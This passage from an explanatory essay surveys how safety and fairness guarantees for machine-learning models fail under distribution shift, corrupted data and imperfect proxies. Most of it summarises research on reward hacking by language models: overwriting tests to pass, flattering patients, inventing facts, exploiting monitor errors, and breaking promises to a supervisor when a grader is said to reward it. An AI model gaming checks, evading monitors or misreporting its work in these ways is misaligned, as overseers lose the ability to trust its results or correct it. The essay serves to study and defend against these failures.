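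Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) apply this worst-case reasoning to fairness in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They assume limits on how far each group's population can shift, then calculate the largest gap possible within those limits, so they don't have to predict how the population will change. For the lender with equal approval rates, a one-point change in either group's base rate can open a gap of at most 0.6 points. If both base rates can move by up to 10 points, the gap is largest when they move in opposite directions, and can reach 12 points.

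Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with US census data and found them usable even when their simplifying assumptions were only roughly true. Such bounds matter because, in these data, a classifier that predicted income from a state's 2014 records could become both less accurate and less fair when the researchers applied it to 2018 records.

Any bound of this kind requires a number for the largest possible shift. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the user either sets this number by design or estimates it from samples with a stated confidence. Before deployment, the user may have no samples from the new population and would then have to guess. The bound may not hold if the actual shift is larger than the guess, but a high guess may produce a bound that no useful model can meet.

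*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness as stability under such changes. If a model approves 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, its overall approval rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The size of this drop is the demographic parity gap, so a model is perfectly stable only if it has no gap.

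Their algorithm trains many models on differently weighted versions of the data and combines them so that the overall rate stays near a chosen target for every mix within a range. They trained it on census data from California and tested it on 11 other states with different racial compositions. In all 11, it stayed closer to the target than the alternatives did. Its rate still varied a little because states differ in more than racial composition. It was generally at least as accurate as the alternatives in these states. On an older income dataset, it lost more accuracy than the alternatives when all of them had to meet a strict version of demographic parity.

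A stable approval rate is different from a stable rate of harm. In the opening example, the rate of harm would stay constant only if the model were equally harmful on easy and hard questions. Making it less harmful on the hard questions or more harmful on the easy ones would achieve this.

### People and policies that change the data

The system causes some shifts. Chen and colleagues give the example of people seeking loans who change the details they report, or stop applying, in response to a lender's policy.

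Suppose half of a lender's applicants have savings of at least £1,000, and 90 per cent of them repay. Of the other half, 60 per cent repay. The lender approves only the first half, so its default rate is 10 per cent. Once the rule is widely known, half of the people with savings below £1,000 borrow £1,000 from relatives for a day. The lender now approves 75 applicants in every 100, of whom 15 default, and its default rate doubles to 20 per cent. The lender can't predict this by reweighting the old records, because everyone in them who showed £1,000 had really saved it. If the rule instead led people to save, and saving made them more likely to repay, the rule might keep working.

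In this case the lender could at least notice that more applicants were over the line. When outcomes change but the inputs look the same, there is no such warning. *Available Guardrails* tested a shift of this kind at severities from 2.5 to 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, newly labelled data restored the share of right answers to 91 per cent, but only because the system answered roughly half as many requests. At 10 per cent, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether. Monitoring was too slow to protect the people already using the system. After 2,000 checks, it had detected the mildest shift only 11 per cent of the time.

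A new policy can also change the data by leading to situations that the old policy rarely met. It could raise the share of hard cases from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, even if it handled every situation exactly as the test predicted. Importance sampling and conformal policy control both correct for this by reweighting, but only where the old policy had some chance of reaching the same situations.

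Operators of electricity networks check that the network would survive the failure of any one component. They could save time by skipping the failures that a quick score rates as harmless. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) explains why historical data can't certify this shortcut when a learned controller runs the network. The controller sets the network's operating conditions, which generally differ from those in the records. Reweighting the records to match the new conditions would require the likelihood ratio between the new conditions and the old ones, which nobody knows.

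The proposed remedy is to check a fresh random sample under the conditions the controller has chosen, which replaces an assumption about the shift with new measurements. This suits problems where engineers can calculate the effects of a failure without causing one, but for an insulin policy, a fresh sample would mean treating more patients.

### Corrupted records

The data may also misrepresent the population because some records are false. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied safety tests that use importance sampling to compare a new policy with a baseline. They found that a small amount of altered data can lead some of these tests to approve a policy worse than the baseline. In simulations with 1,500 genuine records, adding about 3 per cent false records was enough to mislead one kind of test, and far fewer misled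 another.

The analysis covers deliberate tampering because it is the worst case, but accidents can also corrupt data. An algorithm for treating sepsis learned from doctors' handwritten notes, which are easy to misread, and a wrongly configured insulin pump could produce a morning of false readings. The confidence bound does not protect against these errors because it allows only for chance variation among genuine records.

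These tests are fragile because a record's influence grows with its likelihood ratio, which can be enormous. Ozisik and Thomas's algorithm, Panacea, limits this influence by capping the ratio. The user states the largest number of records that might be false and the most those records may raise the estimate of the new policy's performance. Panacea calculates the cap from these two numbers and lowers any ratio above it.

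The cap also lowers the weights of some genuine records, so the test underestimates good policies and keeps the baseline more often. This mistake is safe when the test requires evidence that a policy's performance is high enough. If the test measured harm directly, the cap would make a dangerous policy look safer, so the user would have to rewrite harm as a score in which higher is better.

In the simulations, strict settings made the tests much more resistant to false records, while loose ones added little or no protection. The simulations also gave Panacea the true number of false records, which a hospital would have to estimate. Ozisik and Thomas suggest estimating it from the known error rates of the software that prepares the data, which may work for misread notes but not for deliberate tampering.

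### Whether such a guarantee is worth having

A guarantee that assumes no shift still makes one cause of failure unlikely, which is that an unsafe model passes its test by luck. A model that gives harmful answers 8 per cent of the time on the test population should fail a test with a 5 per cent limit, and its developer would need a good reason to expect an easier population after release. If a model that passed a large test later does too much harm, luck is an unlikely explanation, so the developer can start by looking for a change in the population. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* similarly presents its certificate as an audit tool, not as a safety mechanism that can stand alone.

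The objection is that the guarantee accounts for sampling error but not for the larger error that arises when deployment differs from the data. With 100,000 test questions, the safety margin for the model in the opening example is only about 0.1 percentage points, whereas the change in the mix added 5.6. Barrainkua and colleagues stress that real deployment populations differ systematically from training populations. A user who reads "at most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence" may reasonably think that the figure applies to the population the model will serve.

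The test can even pass the more dangerous of two models and fail the safer one. Suppose a second model gives harmful answers to 5.5 per cent of easy questions and 6 per cent of hard ones. Its rate on the test data is 5.55 per cent, so it should fail, while the first model passes with 4.8. When the mix of questions changes, the second model's rate rises to 5.65 per cent and the first model's to 10.4.

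That failure comes from the user's choice of constraint, and the user can correct it by setting a separate limit for each kind of question. With a limit of 10 per cent on hard questions, the first model would fail whatever the mix. Certifying that limit takes at least 29 hard questions in a row without a harmful answer, which means about 290 test questions when one in ten is hard. The developer can then recalculate the overall limit for any new mix. But separate limits protect only against changes in the proportions of the kinds that someone thought to separate, and only while the questions within each kind stay the same.

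## When the constraint measures something other than the harm

A model can pass a valid test, be used on exactly the population it was tested on, and still do more harm than its user accepts, because the test measured something other than that harm. Nobody can inspect every answer for harm, so developers use a proxy measure, such as the learned cost model in HC-RLHF or a program that flags suspicious code, and any guarantee then applies only to the proxy.

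Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, and the user accepts any model with at most 1 per cent of its answers flagged. An accepted model then gives harmful answers at most about 1.1 per cent of the time. If training changes the harmful answers so that the detector catches only 10 per cent of them, a model that gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time passes the same test.

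Some proxies measure the wrong thing before training begins. Others start out accurate but become misleading, either because training favours the few answers they misjudge or because the model learns behaviour on which nobody has tested them. Comparing a proxy with the true harm before training can find errors that are already common, but it reveals much less about what will happen once a model is trained against the proxy.

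### Proxies that are wrong from the start

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

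A fairness constraint on the proxy would not have helped. Suppose the constraint required predictions of cost to be equally accurate for both groups. An algorithm that predicted every patient's cost perfectly would satisfy it and still direct help away from sick people on whom the health system spends little.

Giving an algorithm more information can make the problem worse. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their records show only arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the algorithm's inputs therefore improves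 its predictions of arrests, but worsens its predictions of crime if crime itself differs little between neighbourhoods.

They prove that, in a model where the feature has a linear effect, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome whenever the feature moves the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, holding the model's other inputs fixed. To check this, a developer needs some information about the true outcome, and the records usually lack it. In their test on about 26,000 felony arrests, they had to simulate who reoffended.

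### Errors that optimisation finds

A proxy can agree well with the truth on a model's ordinary answers and still fail when training maximises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | How often the original model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
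| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If a developer draws pairs of different answers from the original model, the proxy ranks about 92 per cent of them correctly. It errs only on pairs that include the third answer, which the original model rarely gives. But a model trained to maximise the proxy gives the third answer every time. This training raises the average proxy score from 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.40. An advantage of 0.02 in proxy score is enough to cause this, whereas the heavy-tailed case described earlier requires enormous errors.

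The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that scores for unusual answers are unreliable because they depend mostly on superficial features.

Experiments show the same pattern. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training while its true reward stayed near zero. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a model to write stories that a reward model would score highly. The score kept rising, but the model's rating on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

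In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's progress came from a judge's mistakes. They trained the model on medical and scientific questions and had a second language model, the judge, mark each answer against a checklist. Three stronger models marked the same answers but had no influence on training.

Before training, the weaker of two judges agreed with three stronger models on 83 per cent of medical checklist items and wrongly gave credit on about 10 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at items for which the model being trained had just begun to earn credit, since these show what it is learning. All three stronger models rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the better judge, which had agreed with the stronger models on 92 per cent of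 items, the share that all three rejected stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

Even a perfect judge can enforce only what is on the checklist. The stronger models rated the model trained with the better judge higher when they used the checklists, but rated the original model higher when they compared answers without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

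### Penalties triggered by detectors

Developers who expect reward hacking can add a detector to training and reduce the reward whenever it fires. An earlier section showed that penalties can fail even with perfect measurement. A detector adds another problem, because the penalty rewards any change that stops the detector from firing, whether or not the hacking stops.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on three tasks with flawed rewards.

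| Task | Flaw in the reward | Resulting hack |
|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | Submitted code could replace the tests that graded it | Passing without solving the problem |
| Answering medical questions | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Flattering the patient |
| Writing short biographies | Extra detail could earn more than false facts cost | Inventing facts |

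Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, each with a different random seed, which mainly changed the order of the training data. They used two kinds of detector, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) and a larger language model that judged the finished answer. They set both to wrongly flag about 5 per cent of honest answers. They counted a coding run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the model's rate of correct answers fell below half its original level.

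Most coding runs still ended in hacking with a simple penalty from either detector. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained on the same problems with the flaw removed.

To find out whether the detectors were just too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Simulated detectors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy prevented hacking and preserved performance at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones had been equally or more accurate before training.

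### When hacking pays

The rewards in the coding task help to explain this result. A correct program earned 3.5 points, 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. A valid program that failed earned 0.5. A successful hack earned 3.5 if the detector missed it, but only 0.5 if the detector caught it, because the penalty was 3 points. With random errors and 90 per cent accuracy, a hack therefore earned on average

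0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

By the time hacking usually took hold, honest attempts were succeeding about 35 per cent of the time, so their average reward without a detector would be 1.55. If the detector wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten, this average falls by 0.3 to about 1.25, the figure Wong and colleagues give. (They describe the false alarms as affecting only correct attempts, which would make it about 1.45.) Either way, honest attempts get a higher average reward than hacking, so training should favour them.

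With this penalty, an honest attempt earns more than a hack whenever the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is larger than the share of honest attempts that fail. A detector with 90 per cent accuracy meets this condition, since 90 − 10 = 80 and 65 per cent of honest attempts fail. A detector with 70 per cent accuracy doesn't, and a hack then earns 1.4 points, compared with 0.65 for an honest attempt. Doubling the penalty would make the honest attempt earn more again.

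Now suppose that another detector also catches 90 per cent of hacks before training, but the hacks it misses are all of one kind. A hack of that kind always earns the full 3.5 points, which is more than honest attempts average unless they always succeed. A heavier penalty makes no difference because it never applies to these hacks. Although both detectors are equally accurate before training, the model can learn to exploit this one, whereas the other's random errors give it no pattern to learn.

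Real detectors' errors have patterns. In the biography task, the probe caught 68 per cent of the hacks in the data used to build it, but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during training. In the coding task, hacking first grew through errors the probe had from the beginning, and further training then made the probe less accurate. Four language models were similarly accurate as judges before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy. Models trained with the most capable judge solved 19.4 per cent of problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with the judge used in most experiments.

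### Designs that reduced hacking

Wong and colleagues then varied how they used the detectors. Heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but also made training more likely to focus on avoiding the detector. In the harshest design, where the penalty was doubled and grew with the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into wrong answers. An alternative is to discard flagged answers, so that the model learns nothing from them. This had no benefit with the judge, but with the probe it prevented the later loss of accuracy, though not the hacking that exploited the probe's original errors.

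Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a detector, 60 per cent of runs on an easier set ended in hacking, compared with every run on the standard problems. The arithmetic above suggests that easier problems should also help when a detector is used. The original model solved 20 per cent of the standard problems, and at that rate a detector with 90 per cent accuracy only makes the average rewards for hacking and honest work equal. The model solved 49 per cent of the easier problems, which would raise the average reward for honest work from 0.8 to about 1.7.

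For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues combined these findings. They made the detectors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or discarded the answers the probe flagged.

| Task | Detector | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction in hacking | 23 points less hacking |
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | 22 points less hacking |
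| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86 points less hacking |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points less hacking |

Some of these designs brought hacking back to its level before training. In the medical task, the improved probe lowered performance by about one point, and the improved judge did not lower it. The probe failed on biographies, so the method does not work on every task. Removing two parts of the method, the easier problems and the discarding of answers, slightly improved the result on biographies.

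The experiments used flaws the researchers knew about and one small model that did not reason in writing. The researchers also set the judge's threshold using examples from each task, which a developer can't do without knowing what the hack will look like.

### Detectors trained on behaviour

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had more success with a penalty. Their model, Qwen3-8B, wrote programs and could edit the visible tests. The researchers wanted to discourage attempted shortcuts, so they trained a detector to recognise attempts in the model's internal states, whether or not the attempts worked. Successful shortcuts were the wrong proxy for this behaviour. Where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful shortcuts did badly at recognising attempts, and most ranked attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

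A program earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty weight times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1.

| Penalty weight | Share of passing programs that cheated |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2–3% |
| 10 | 1–5% |

With a penalty weight of 0.5, a shortcut that the detector catches still earns at least half a point, while an honest failure earns nothing. At a weight of 1 the two can tie, and the cheating disappeared when training continued for about three times as long. Above 1, a caught shortcut earns less than an honest failure. With strong penalties, the share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8 per cent to 27–32 per cent. The share that also passed a hidden set of tests rose from 3–6 per cent to only about 16 per cent, so many honest programs were still wrong.

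The choice of detector mattered as much as the weight. When Jiang and colleagues used a simple text classifier for the penalty, also with a weight of 10, cheating fell at first but later rose to 46 per cent of passing programs. By then the classifier missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. Their own detector, which was not used in that training run, flagged 96 per cent of them.

These results come from a model instructed to pass the tests by any means necessary. Penalties have also worked in a larger model without that instruction. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to hack coding tasks could spread into wider misbehaviour, and that penalising the hacks largely prevented this. They knew which hacks were possible and could label them reliably, so their result shows how well a penalty can work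 when the detector is very good.

### Penalties that change during training

If training keeps exposing new errors in a proxy, developers can keep adding penalties. Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, has a separate language model read a sample of recent answers every five training steps. That model looks for habits the reward model seems to favour and writes a penalty for at most one new habit each time. A judge then applies all the current penalties to every answer.

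The final model scored 60.5 on the writing benchmark, compared with 54.8 for a model trained on the reward model alone. On a benchmark of mental-health conversations, the scores were 3.80 and 3.37. In both tasks, the reward model's scores were lower with Dynalize, as one would expect if part of their usual rise came from exploiting the reward model's errors.

The benchmarks are proxies too. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the mental-health conversations, so it might have favoured answers without the habits it had penalised. Baldo and colleagues repeated that evaluation with other judges, and the advantage remained. More fundamentally, the method reacts only to habits that have already appeared in several answers. This may be acceptable for a tiresome phrase, but not for a harm that is serious the first time it happens.

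### Learning what the grader wants

A model penalised for bad behaviour can learn to avoid the behaviour, or to avoid whatever its grader marks down. Its answers will be the same in either case as long as the grader is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell which of the two a model has learned.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted tasks finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor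 not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model followed the supposed grader much more strongly than the early version did. If it had followed its developers' wishes instead, the first column would show fewer broken promises than the second. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. On coding style, the model's tendency to follow the grader also grew during training, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed little. The growth was weaker and less certain on some coding tasks.

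Training a model to hack rewards seems to make it respond more strongly to a grader's preferences. When the documents changed what the grader preferred, an unmodified open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its coding style by an average of 33 percentage points. A version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards shifted by 86 points.

The o3 run shows that reinforcement learning can make good behaviour depend on what a model expects its grader to reward. It was not an experiment on detectors, so it doesn't show that detector penalties cause grader-pleasing. If a model behaves differently when it expects no grading, its answers in a safety test and in deployment come from different populations even when the prompts are the same, and a larger sample doesn't fix this.

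Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI finding that penalizing a model's written reasoning can fail to stop reward hacking while making the reasoning a less reliable guide to whether it is happening.

### Better measures

The most direct fix is to measure the harm itself, or something closer to it. Predicting illness instead of cost would address the bias in the health algorithm, and Mahmoud and colleagues' better judge removed most of the false progress. But improving a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test may not make it safe to optimise. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the habits they had found. Its accuracy on test data rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and a new model trained against it still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits.

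The developer also cannot find the remaining errors by studying the training record more closely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong. If the checker accepts the same answers, the model receives the same rewards and the training record looks the same, whether all of those answers are correct or some are wrong. Any alarm based on that record therefore sounds equally often in both cases. Detecting the errors requires information from outside the record, such as an audit of whether a sample of accepted answers is actually correct.

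An audit can be small if the tolerated error rate is not too low. For a limit of 5 per cent, the 59 clean trials calculated earlier would be enough. Moya and colleagues also feed audit results back into training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.

### Keeping a detector out of training

Developers can also reserve one detector for testing, for the same reason that a Seldonian algorithm holds out data. A model that has never been trained against a detector has not been rewarded for exploiting the detector's errors. The detector that Jiang and colleagues held out caught nearly all the cheating that the text classifier missed.

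Wong and colleagues' results are less encouraging. In three of their runs, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43 per cent, and that of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Language models apparently share some weaknesses, so a reserved detector should work differently from the one used in training, and people should check some of its results. Developers also have to limit how often they use it, just as they can't keep retesting new models on the same held-out data.

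### Removing the flaw

A penalty is unnecessary if the forbidden behaviour earns no reward. In the coding task, the developers could prevent submitted programs from replacing the tests. Wong and colleagues used models trained without this loophole as the standard for their penalties to match, and they conclude that better monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training tasks.

This requires someone to find the flaw, and blocking one shortcut may leave another available. In a version of Jiang and colleagues' task, the model could not edit the tests, but it still took shortcuts in about a fifth of attempts. The instructions said explicitly that shortcuts would count as success. Without that permission, the rate was about 1 per cent before any reinforcement learning. No comparable repair exists for stories and counselling conversations, because their quality has no exact test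 and the flaw is in the learned score itself.
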